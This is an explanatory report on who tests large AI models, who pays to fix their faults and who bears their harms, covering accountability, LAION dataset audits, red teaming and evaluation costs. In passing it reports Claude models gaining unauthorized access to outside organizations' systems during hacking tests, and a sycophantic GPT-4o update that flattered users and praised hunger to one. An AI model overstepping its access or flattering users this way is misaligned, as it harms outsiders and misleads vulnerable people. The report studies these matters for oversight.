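# Who audits large AI models and who bears the cost of their harms

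## Background: building, testing and answering for a large model

A large AI model is a program that a company trains with very large amounts of data and computing power, then offers for many purposes, such as coding, customer service and medical advice. Researchers also call it a foundation model, because other firms build their own products on it. Its developer is the organization that trains it and decides on its release. Frontier models are the most capable large models of their time, and only a few companies build them.

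Large AI models can do harm in ordinary ways, such as giving a wrong answer about a drug dose, and in less familiar ones, such as helping someone break into a hospital's network. Often, one group of people looks for these faults, another fixes them, and a third lives with the ones nobody caught.

### One model, from data to the public

Claude Opus 5, which the US developer Anthropic released in July 2026, was developed in a fairly typical way, starting with data. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a short form for the European market, Anthropic reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. They came from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), sites that Anthropic's own crawler visited, licensed and privately obtained collections, the chats of users who allowed it, other AI models and texts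 on paper. The form has one sentence on removing illegal material, which mentions filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking.

An outsider who suspected that the data included private medical records could not confirm or rule this out from that. Website owners can tell the crawler to stay away, and users can withhold their chats. Otherwise, almost no one but the developer can find or remove a harm at this stage, and even the developer cannot remove every harm. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) that filtering the data cannot deal with harms that depend on context, and that most of its effective testing and repair came later.

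Training has two parts. Pretraining gives the model its general abilities, and post-training shapes it into an assistant by rewarding some answers over others. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots. One kind, the "helpful-only" version, has no safeguards, so testers can see what the model could do for someone who got around them. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the company also hires workers through data platforms to choose between answers and to attack the model. At this stage, staff, hired workers and invited outsiders can find faults, but only the developer can fix them, and it can do so before the public uses the model.

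In the main round of testing, which came next, Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house, on subjects that included weapons, hacking, child safety, political bias and honesty. It gave early snapshots to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and hired three outside firms to attack the safeguards. The resulting card is more than 190 pages long. Outsiders can learn a good deal from it about what the company tested but much less about how to check the results, since many of the tests and the versions of the model without safeguards stay inside the company.

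Once a model is released, people outside the company that built it can look for faults. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* announced that the model was now the default on one of the company's paid plans, so anyone with access, including other firms, could start finding them. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, offers Opus 5 to its own customers with filters that AWS manages and, on one of the two services offering it, with "zero data retention" switched on by default. That setting protects customers' data, but it probably also leaves fewer records in which anyone other than the customer could later find a problem.

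A firm that builds on the model can add a filter, reword its instructions or stop using the model, but it usually cannot retrain the original. *Under the radar?* (2024), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns that further training by a customer can override built-in safety features. The institute's map of the supply chain ends with people who may never have touched the product, such as patients or job applicants. They may be the first to feel a harm, but they cannot repair the model and may not even know that one was used.

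A developer can see signs of a problem before release and still not fix it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests had looked good and a small trial group had liked the new version. A few expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update.

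Users complained, and by Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Any of them could have noticed the fault, but they had no way to restore the old version themselves.

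This holds for closed models, whose developers keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) private. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so outsiders can repair it themselves, but the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

### Holding a developer to account

Finding a fault does not oblige anyone to do anything about it. That takes accountability, a word people often use to mean little more than good behavior. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007), a paper about European government, defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

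Openness alone does not meet this definition, because a company can publish a great deal without any particular body having the job of reading it and asking questions. For Bovens, being held to account differs from merely giving out information because a sanction is possible, even if nobody ever uses it. The sanction can be informal, such as bad publicity.

NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, applied a similar idea to AI in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024). The report describes accountability as a chain in which information about a system supports independent evaluation, and evaluation leads to consequences such as liability and regulation. Standards have to come first, because evaluators need something to check a system against. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make meaningful standards, and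 strong incentives to meet them, a condition of useful auditing.

Put together, the chain has four links. Someone sets a standard, someone checks, someone must answer, and someone can impose a consequence.

Different bodies can be responsible for exposing a problem and for enforcing a remedy. Bovens points out that public audit offices can expose waste but usually cannot order a remedy, so they depend on parliaments to apply pressure. Most outside testers of AI can, at best, expose problems and depend on others to force a remedy.

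One company can also fill several of these links, as one of Anthropic's own judgments shows. Its policy on catastrophic risks includes a threshold for whether a model could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to create a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic wrote that threshold, ran the tests, concluded that Opus 5 falls below it and published its reasons. The conclusion may well be right, but the same company filled the first two links and chose much of what it would answer for, which leaves the fourth link to courts, customers and governments. Under some recent US laws and bills, independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies that government licenses or recognizes, would do part of the checking.

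### Evaluation, red teaming and audit

People in the field use terms such as "evaluation" and "auditing" inconsistently. When the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts in early 2024, two described evaluation as part of auditing and another two described the reverse. The definitions below are common, but not everyone in the field uses them.

An evaluation tests what a model does or can do under stated conditions. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that yield a score for comparing models. In one of the Opus 5 tests, Anthropic gave the model known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. It succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts. Anthropic had switched off its own safeguards and the test setup lacked some of the browser's normal defenses, so the score measures what the model can do without those protections, which is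 more than an ordinary user could get it to do.

That was first-party work, meaning that the developer did it itself. Third-party work comes from people outside the developer. The UK AI Security Institute had an early snapshot of Opus 5 attack a simulated company network, and the model completed the attack in 8 of 10 attempts. Anthropic published the institute's findings word for word, though they differ somewhat from its own. The company's summary places Opus 5 below its stronger model, Mythos 5, at cyberattacks, while the institute found the two similar. Both can be true because the tests covered different tasks. Anthropic's focused on building an attack from a single software flaw, where Mythos 5 was well ahead, while the institute's involved working through a network with weak security and no defenders on duty. Anthropic's results alone would have given readers a more reassuring picture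 of Opus 5.

Red teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its faults. It has no fixed list of questions, and its results depend heavily on who is trying and for how long. For GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages. Ten people began testing early snapshots in March 2024, and by the last phase 65 were testing near-final versions through the phone app. OpenAI then turned much of what they produced into repeatable tests. Such tests can be used to evaluate later models, which is one reason the quality of red teaming matters beyond the model being tested.

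An audit checks a model, dataset or company against a stated standard or claim and reports a judgment. It can cover matters that no model test would reveal, such as whether managers overruled the safety staff or whether the company tested the same version it later sold. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous outside checks with deep, secure access to non-public information, and much existing work falls short of that. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian research center, compared Anthropic's card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google, and judged how transparent and verifiable they were. It is a third-party audit in the broad sense, but it examined documentation and did not set out to test the models. Developers sometimes call their own work an audit too. The "automated behavioral audit" in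 the Opus 5 card is a set of tests that Anthropic ran on its own model.

### The outside testers

Academics build many of the tests that others use. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led work on ExploitGym, a public collection of 869 real software flaws that Anthropic used to test Opus 5. Their collaborators included people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so outside tests are not always fully independent of AI companies.

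Nonprofits such as METR, which specializes in evaluating frontier models, may get material that the public never sees. Journalists cannot inspect a model's training and work from what users can see, but their reporting can make a fault harder for a developer to ignore. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report from the sycophancy episode about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for encouragement. ChatGPT replied with lines praising hunger.

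Commercial evaluators sell testing as a service. Three firms attacked the Opus 5 safeguards under contract. Anthropic reports that one of them, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 100 hours and completed one of the set tasks, using a method that the company did not expect to work on other tasks. A second firm, 10a Labs, spent about 16 hours and completed none.

Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release by arrangement with the developers. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which these two institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before launch, which is some of the better evidence that outside work leads to changes.

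### Three costs

All this work costs money, and so does leaving it undone. For a dye factory on a river, the cost of testing is what somebody pays to sample the water. The cost of repair is the price of a filter on the outflow pipe or a change of dye. If nobody installs the filter, villagers downstream lose their fish and some of their health, which is the cost of the harm.

Economists call the village's loss an externality, a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. The factory's owners weigh the price of a filter against their own profits and leave out the dead fish. Unless a law, a lawsuit or a sense of shame makes them count that loss, they will tend to buy too little filtering. The villagers can also end up paying for the testing, on top of the damage, if they have to hire the chemist.

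The comparison with AI is imperfect, since many of the people at risk from a large model are also its customers and benefit from it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that outsiders receive the benefits and bear the risks of systems they have little ability to scrutinize or contest. Other people never chose to take part. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real computer systems of outside organizations in four incidents. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 records for cases in which a model might have reached the internet during a hacking test. It found the fourth after noticing, while gathering records to share with METR, that the first scan had missed some records. Anthropic paid for the search, but the outside organizations bore the intrusions, which came from testing meant to make the models safer.

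So different people can bear the three costs, and shifting one does not shift the others. A developer might pay generously for tests but leave strangers to bear the harm, or pay damages after an accident that an unpaid graduate student had warned about. One group of researchers argues that developers leave much of the search for harms to people with far fewer resources than their own. To what extent is that true, and for which costs? Who pays to find the faults in large models, who pays to fix them, and who bears the damage? Can the person who finds a harm hold anyone accountable for it?

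## The argument that auditing is left to researchers with few resources

The complaint that developers leave the search for harms to people with less money predates ChatGPT and began with image datasets. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined a huge public collection of web images and captions and concluded that gathering it had been far easier than cleaning it would be. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared it with a collection more than five times as large. They wrote that companies and institutes with abundant computing power assemble such datasets, while the thorough checking often falls to "critical scholars with little resources".

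As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Gathering a huge dataset to train a model takes less effort than checking it for harm and cleaning it up.
2. The organizations that do the gathering and training have plenty of money and computing power, but spend little of either on checking.
3. Outsiders with far smaller budgets therefore do most of the thorough checking.
4. The people whom the missed faults hurt most had no say in any of this.
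5. Whoever creates a risk for others should pay to check it first.

Conclusion: developers are pushing onto others a cost that they should carry themselves.

Most of the evidence comes from datasets, and the evidence for finished models is weaker. The moral claim, that whoever creates a risk should pay to check it, needs a separate defense.

### LAION-400M and the three asymmetries

In 2021, the German nonprofit LAION released LAION-400M, a list of about 414 million web images, each with its alt text, the description a web page supplies for people who cannot see the image. OpenAI had trained CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, on 400 million pairs that it kept private, and LAION wanted an open version of that dataset. LAION took its pairs from Common Crawl and filtered them with CLIP, dropping those with a similarity score below 0.3.

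When Birhane and colleagues searched the collection for ordinary words such as "aunty", they got pornography, some of it showing rape. Of the 37,769 captions that contained the word "Latina", 28% had a sexual term in the text or the web address, and LAION's filter had marked fewer than one in ten of those as unsafe. The count is rough because the list of sexual terms included "hot" and "adult", which must have caught some innocent captions.

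The CLIP filter was also flawed. It gave a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins a score of 0.28 when paired with a caption about an astronaut and the American flag, and 0.31 when paired with one about a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit. A cutoff of 0.3 would have removed the accurate caption and kept the insulting one.

The authors drew three asymmetries from this between making a dataset and correcting it. One was effort. LAION had said that every $5,000 it received would add at least a billion samples. The authors give no matching price for cleaning and say only that it could be far higher. Their example is Conceptual Captions, an earlier and much smaller dataset whose makers separately filtered the images, the text and the match between them. The image filters alone discarded more than 65% of the candidates.

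The $5,000 also excludes the expensive parts, because Common Crawl had already crawled the web and OpenAI had already trained CLIP. The gap in effort is probably large, but nobody measured it. Larger datasets make the problem worse because even a good filter misses many images. If one image in a thousand shows sexual abuse, a dataset of a billion images contains a million such images.

The paper also describes an asymmetry in which advances the field adopts. Machine learning researchers adopt faster training methods at once and ethical corrections slowly, if at all. ImageNet, a dataset central to modern computer vision, came out in 2009, but its curators addressed its offensive categories and privacy problems only between 2019 and 2021. By then engineers could train a leading image model in under 11 minutes. Even after the curators advised dropping most of the categories for people, Google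 trained new models on the full version and Tencent built a dataset that included most of the discarded categories. The dataset had already been tested and the remedy was known, but the people using it had no reason to apply the remedy.

The last asymmetry was in labor, by which the authors meant distress. They reported nausea and headaches from sifting through the images, and they worked away from their offices so that colleagues would not see the screen. They also wrote that such work draws hostile criticism from other AI researchers, and that this discourages people from doing more of it. This is one small group's account of its own experience, so it cannot show how common the problem is, but it does describe a burden of testing that would not appear in any budget.

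The paper does not argue for taking LAION-400M down. It praises LAION for letting outsiders see what such data contain, and points out that three earlier image datasets kept circulating after their makers withdrew them and appeared in hundreds of later papers. It calls for a license limiting the data to research, and for independent auditors who could go into large companies and publish what they found. It is harsher about LAION's handling of rights, because LAION left the dataset's users to respect copyright and to take out people who wanted to be removed.

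### From 400 million pairs to 2 billion

By 2023 LAION had released LAION-5B, and its English part, LAION-2B-en, held 2.32 billion pairs. To compare it with LAION-400M, Birhane and colleagues drew 100,000 captions at random from each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets, or 3.2 million captions from the smaller and 12.8 million from the larger. They ran these through pysentimiento, a free program that gives a text three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. A caption failed if any of the three scores was above 0.5. The Hate Content Rate is the percentage that failed:

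Hate Content Rate = 100 × (captions with any score above 0.5) ÷ (captions sampled)

The central estimates of the rate were 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en, a rise of about 15%. The paper's headline figure is a more conservative rise of about 12%, because it compares the top of the margin of error for the smaller dataset with the bottom of the margin for the larger.

The number of bad captions rose from 298 to 344 in every 100,000. The total rose from about 1.2 million to about 8 million, which matters more to anyone who has to clean the data. Most of that increase would have happened even at the old rate, because the dataset was so much bigger.

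This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale on hateful content, because LAION also loosened its filter, lowering the required similarity score from 0.30 to 0.28. The paper lists this as a possible cause of the increase, and adds that LAION may have scraped worse parts of the web to reach its target. The evidence supports a claim about this particular dataset better than a general claim that larger datasets contain more hateful content.

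The hate detector also adds some doubt, because failures are so rare that a small error rate could account for much of the total. The comparison between the two datasets should be less affected, since the same error would apply to both. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the study, notes that nobody had checked how well pysentimiento handles different varieties of English. It also reports that LAION's own safety filter, which looks only at images, was no substitute, since 0.24% of the pairs the filter passed as safe had captions that scored as hateful.

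In the other half of the 2023 study, the researchers tested what models learn from such data. They took three versions of CLIP with the same design and size, each trained on a different dataset, and showed each one 597 photographs from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same gray T-shirt and a neutral expression. The model had to choose the best of eight labels for each face. One was "human being", and the others, copied from a test by OpenAI, were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

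| Training data | All faces labeled "human being" | Black women labeled "criminal" | Black men labeled "criminal" | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private 400 million pairs | 13.4% | 22.1% | 20.4% | 75.3% |
| LAION-400M | 18.6% | 21.2% | 14.0% | 73.9% |
| LAION-2B-en | 9.4% | 41.3% | 77.4% | 75.4% |

When the model was trained on the larger LAION dataset, the share of Black men it labeled as criminals rose more than fivefold. Its score on ImageNet, the standard measure of progress, also rose by 1.5 percentage points, so a developer who checked only that score would have concluded that the model had improved.

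The low figures for "human being" are weaker evidence than they look, because seven of the eight choices were insults and few people on the web caption a portrait "a photo of a human being". The change between datasets is harder to explain away, but the authors called these models brittle. They wrote that someone could reverse the results by rewording the labels or picking a smaller model, and that training settings they could not control had probably played a part too. In their defense, they said they had made the most ordinary choice at every step, copying the official example code, and had still got this outcome.

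### What later studies found

Those models are now several generations old. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after another outside team found illegal images in it. Later research has supported part of the 2023 result and qualified the rest.

The same group published the first follow-up, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), which tested 14 models. When trained on more data, the larger models again labeled more Black and Latino men as criminals, while the smaller models labeled 20% fewer Black men and 47% fewer Latino men that way. The Mozilla Foundation (2024), where Birhane was an adviser, announced the study under a headline that linked bigger datasets to more such labels and made no exception for small models.

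*DataComp* (2023) suggests that the worst figures from 2023 depended on the particular data and setup. The project, which compared ways of filtering web data, ran a similar face test on its own models and found that they gave non-human labels to at most 0.1% of faces in any group. However, its test was easier to pass because the choices included ordinary labels for race and gender, and the 0.1% does not cover the label "criminal".

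Other work suggests that the contents of the data matter more than the amount. Sarridis and Kompatsiaris (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 public models. Bigger models did better on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and score (1 would be a perfect match). On a test that mixes several biases, the correlation was only 0.05, or practically zero. Carefully selected training data brought gains of up to 25% over unselected data of similar size. The biases tested were misleading cues in pictures, which are less serious than labelling people as criminals.

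In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP models trained on larger datasets reproduced subtler human biases about faces.

Scale does not remove racism from models, and choosing the data carefully does more to reduce it, but the stronger claim that scale itself makes models more racist has not held up. The weaker claim still supports the argument about who bears the cost, because careful selection is the expensive step that the makers of these datasets had cut down on.

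### OpenAI's check of CLIP

Birhane and colleagues cited CLIP as evidence that rich developers check their models too little. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs but tested it for racial bias on only 10,000 photographs of faces, equal to 0.0025% of the training set. They complained that companies see size as a good thing when training a model but as an obstacle when they have to check it.

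The contrast between the number of faces and the size of the training data proves less than it seems to. The faces were used to test the model, and the number of photographs a test needs does not depend on how much data the model was trained on. Ten thousand photographs can measure a rate to within about one percentage point, whether the model was trained on a million pairs or a billion. The paper's face test used 597 photographs.

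OpenAI's small test also found a fault in CLIP. As Birhane and colleagues reported in 2021, CLIP put about 14% of the images of Black people under labels such as "gorilla" or "criminal". OpenAI published this result and warned that any deployed use of CLIP was out of scope. LAION then used CLIP to decide what went into its dataset. In this case a rich developer found the fault at its own expense, and the fault still ended up in other people's models.

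The test could not show what was in the training data. If a kind of image occurs once in a million pairs, only about one in a hundred samples of 10,000 would include it, so finding rare but terrible material requires searching the whole collection. Only OpenAI could have done that search. The CLIP example is therefore better evidence of unequal access than of a test that was too small.

### Who should have to prove what

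Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, worked on AI ethics at Google until the company dismissed her, and later founded the nonprofit Distributed AI Research Institute. She has proposed that companies should have to prove their products harmless, instead of the public having to prove harm. In *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, she asked why technology should be exempt from this requirement when food, toys, cars and medicine are not. She added that laws that react to harm slow nobody down, and that critics get too "bogged down" in demonstrating damage to think about what they would rather build.

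The burden of proof determines whether a company can sell an untested model. When the public must show that a model is harmful, the model stays on sale until someone finds the time and money to test it. Requiring the company to show that the model is safe would keep it off the market until the company had done so, which gives the company a strong reason to pay for the tests. This change would shift the cost of testing to the developer without anyone having to settle how dangerous models are.

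The comparison with other industries is less exact than it sounds. In the interview, Gebru said those industries have to warn people about potential harms. That is a much lighter duty than proving safety, and AI developers already give some of these warnings in their system cards. The rules also differ by product. In the United States, a drug company must show a regulator that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, while carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards.

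Medicine is the closest match to what Gebru wants, but a drug trial tests one product for a specific condition, whereas a large model has no fixed list of uses. No set of tests could prove that a model will never do harm. A company could be required to show that its model stays below set limits for specific dangers, much as Anthropic did for Opus 5 with the company's own weapons threshold. To shift the burden of proof, someone other than the company would have to set those limits.

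A strict rule would also have hit LAION harder than OpenAI. A nonprofit funded by donations could hardly have proved 414 million pairs harmless, so it would probably have released nothing, while private datasets would have continued as before. In 2021, Birhane and colleagues asked whether telling people not to release data they cannot clean would leave the field to the large organizations that can afford the cleaning. They left the question open, and it remains the best objection to applying Gebru's rule to everyone alike.

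Her point about lost time stands whatever one thinks of the rule. She said on the podcast *Through to Thriving* (Navaroli, 2025) that she had studied engineering because she liked building things and had ended up constantly telling people "Don't do this, don't do that". Even when grants or salaries fund the work, capable researchers who document someone else's product have less time for other projects, such as the language tools for Tigrinya speakers that Gebru's institute has been working on.

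### Where the argument fails and where it holds

The main example fits the argument badly, because LAION was not a rich company leaving scholars to deal with the problems in its data. It asked the public for money, and Hugging Face, Doodlebot and Stability AI sponsored LAION-5B. Stability AI did have a commercial interest, since it also released Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION's data. But the sponsors also had a link to the auditing, since a researcher at Hugging Face co-wrote the later version of the hate study.

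The richest developers hardly appear in these audits because they published no training data to audit. Researchers could measure how OpenAI's CLIP labeled faces, and found it worse at recognizing human beings than the version trained on LAION-400M, but they could not inspect CLIP's training data to find out why. LAION received more scrutiny than OpenAI because it was more open. If critics and regulators treat the number of published faults as a measure of carelessness, they will punish the organizations that allow outsiders to inspect their work.

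The claim that checking takes more resources than gathering was sound for datasets in 2023. Birhane and colleagues noted that downloading LAION-2B-en took 6.2 terabytes of storage. A few hard drives would hold that, but analyzing the contents took far more computing power than they had. They noticed an overwhelming number of screenshots but didn't have the resources to count them.

Two years later, a university-led team did something close to what they could not. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used AI tools to label the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people in pictures across the entire smaller dataset. They trained their labeling programs on cases where three other AI models agreed, then had two people check 648 images. The two checkers did not agree very often on race, and the program agreed with them almost as often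 as they agreed with each other.

The results were much more specific than any a sample had produced. Among images whose captions contained words about crime, people who looked Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict, and people who looked Black 51% more often. The team also traced bias from the data to the models. How often words such as "sailor" appeared with pictures of men or of women predicted 60 to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. The same analysis was inconclusive for race.

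AI has thus greatly reduced the human labor this kind of audit requires, and people no longer have to look at most of the images themselves. The team still needed supercomputers at two German research centers and some lucky timing. LAION distributes only links to images, which stop working as web pages disappear, and the team had saved its copy in September 2022, when about 91% of the images were still available. Nobody could repeat the audit on the training data for Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic has published only a short summary of it.

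Training a frontier model takes computing power that only a few companies can buy, while testing the finished model costs a small fraction of that, as the roughly 100 hours one firm spent on the Opus 5 safeguards suggest. Outside testing would still be cheap compared with training even if it became ten times as expensive, so the premise that building is easier than checking does not carry over from datasets to frontier models.

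Researchers who might audit AI companies have fewer resources than the companies do. In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) argue that the pursuit of scale has made AI research too expensive for most university laboratories, and that many now depend on industry for computing power. Researchers who might audit these companies therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

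Some people in industry make the same complaint. Chen, Storchan and Kurshan, two of whom worked at the bank J.P. Morgan, titled part of *Beyond Fairness Metrics* (2021) "Too big to audit". They wrote that outside auditors must first get safe access to the data and then find the computing power to analyze it or to retrain a model. They cited an estimate that retraining on ImageNet from scratch costs more than $1 million.

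That price is old, and most audits don't involve retraining, but answering some of the most useful questions does require it. Girrbach and colleagues would have had to retrain CLIP from scratch to learn whether a different training method would pass on less bias, and they left that to others. A developer can run such an experiment on its own models whenever it thinks the answer is worth the money.

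Some auditing belongs outside the companies, however rich they are. If developers did all of it, even thoroughly and at their own expense, people would have to take their word for the results, and self-audits are less credible than independent ones, as Birhane and colleagues wrote in the later version of their study. The argument therefore has to be about who pays for outside audits and how much the auditors may see. Payment is also a problem, because an auditor paid by the company is no longer fully independent.

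Only a narrower version of the argument holds up. Developers decide how big a model to build, what goes into it and how much of it outsiders may examine. Outsiders do part of the checking that those decisions make necessary, with less computing power and less information, and nothing obliges developers to make up the difference. This is true both of a closed frontier model that is cheap to test and of an open dataset that is expensive to clean. The claim is about testing, and the LAION studies alone cannot show who pays for repairs or damage.

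A developer could answer this version of the argument without taking the testing back in-house. In 2023, Birhane and colleagues asked companies to audit their own data but said this would never be enough. They also called on funders and regulators to set aside computing power for independent auditors who have no institution to supply it.

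## What it costs to evaluate a large model from outside

Evaluating a large model from outside requires computing power, staff and, for some tests, laboratories and dozens of human subjects. The free computing power that Birhane and colleagues wanted funders to set aside for independent auditors would cover only part of the cost. Much of that cost recurs whenever the developer releases a new version. A benchmark run can cost a few hundred dollars, while a study of whether a model helps amateurs do laboratory biology can cost hundreds of thousands.

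### Fees for using the model

Outsiders usually test a closed model through the same paid service that business customers use, and the developer charges by the token. Testing a model on a set of short quiz questions costs little. Testing an agent costs far more, because it works through a task in many steps, uses tools such as a web browser, and rereads its earlier work as it goes.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) published one of the most detailed breakdowns of evaluation costs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, and paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. An average run used about 115,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

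Costs vary widely around that average. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found from the leaderboard's records that a single coding task cost from $0.08 to $32, depending on the price of the model and on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. Testing one agent on most of the leaderboard's benchmarks cost a median of about $800, usually for a single attempt at each task. The most expensive run of GAIA, a set of 165 research questions, cost $2,829 before any discount for repeated text. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost of more than $2,200 for one pass of a coding benchmark that includes images.

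Cheaper tokens have not reliably made testing cheaper. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, spent $3.76 per task on Claude Fable 5.1, 20% more than on the previous version. Anthropic had cut its price for rereading stored text by three quarters, but the new model wrote about 1.7 times as much. The tests also get harder. On a later version of the company's index, Fable 5.1 cost $4.47 per task at its cheapest setting, more than its most expensive setting had cost on the earlier version.

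An evaluator can save money by telling a model to think less, but this changes the result. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, generated 10.3 million tokens on the index at its lowest effort setting and 54.3 million at its highest, and its score rose from 43 to 57. Someone testing for dangerous abilities would have to pay for the highest setting, since a determined attacker would use it.

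### A worked example

Suppose a small nonprofit wants to know how often an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in web pages. Its bill would be:

Cost = (tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token) + (staff hours × hourly cost)

The group writes 200 tasks and runs each one five times, because an agent may resist a trick once and fall for it the next time. The GPT-6 Astra figures are a reasonable guide to the number of tokens per run. At its highest setting, that model cost $6.24 per task at an average price of $7.70 per million tokens, or about 800,000 tokens per task. The 1,000 runs would therefore use about 800 million tokens.

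The price of a test depends on the kinds of tokens it uses. Artificial Analysis assumes that 70% are stored text that the model rereads, which is billed at a discount, 20% are new input and 10% are output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists these at $0.20, $8 and $40 per million tokens, so the average price per million is 0.7 × $0.20 + 0.2 × $8 + 0.1 × $40, or $5.74. At that price, the test's 800 million tokens cost $4,592. The table repeats the calculation for two OpenAI models, using prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and also shows the cost of testing four versions of each model in a year.

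| Model | Average price per million tokens | Usage fees for one version | Usage fees for four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $5.74 | $4,592 | $18,368 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $5.88 | $4,704 | $18,816 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $1.47 | $1,176 | $4,704 |
| All three | | $10,472 | $41,888 |

By early December, about three months after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra, a pace of about four versions a year.

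The group must also pay its staff. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week. If the group spends 40 hours on setup, then 80 hours reading transcripts and writing up each version, the first evaluation takes 120 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour including overheads, the staff time costs $12,000 and brings the total to $16,592. A year of 12 evaluations takes 1,000 hours of staff time, which costs $100,000 and brings the year's total to about $142,000.

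These numbers are rough. Without the discount for stored text, the fees for one version of Fable 5.2 would nearly double, to $8,960. OpenAI offers up to 40% off eligible requests that can wait eight hours, but that discount is hard to use for agent tests because an agent needs the answer to one step before it can start the next. At OpenAI's prices, running 1,000 short sessions on a modest machine adds only about $120. A hacking test would need much stronger isolation, as Anthropic learned when its models broke into real systems during tests.

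In this example, staff account for about 70% of the bill. Even if the developers waived every usage fee, the nonprofit would still need $100,000. That sum would be trivial for a developer, but it could take up most of a small research grant.

### Tests that need human subjects

Some questions can only be answered by studying people, however many tokens an evaluator can afford. For example, an evaluator can't tell from a chatbot's high score on a biology exam whether it could help an amateur make a virus, because the amateur would still have to understand the advice, pick the right chemicals and keep cells alive.

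*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. They were given tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The others could use the internet but not AI. Everyone worked without a teacher for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous microbes.

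Leading models had outscored experts on written tests of related skills. In the laboratory, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group got further through most of the steps, however. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or even made success less likely. An evaluator who relied on the written tests would probably have expected a much larger effect.

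The participants attended 37 sessions on average, which adds up to about 22,600 paid hours. At $15 an hour, the minimum wage in Massachusetts, where the trial took place, that would be about $340,000, more than eight times the leaderboard's bill. That estimate excludes bonuses, materials, laboratory space and the scientists' salaries. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, so the industry paid for part of this outside test.

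Even this trial was too small. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because fewer did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, raising that chance to 90% would take more than 400 people in each group, and about $1.9 million in minimum wages alone.

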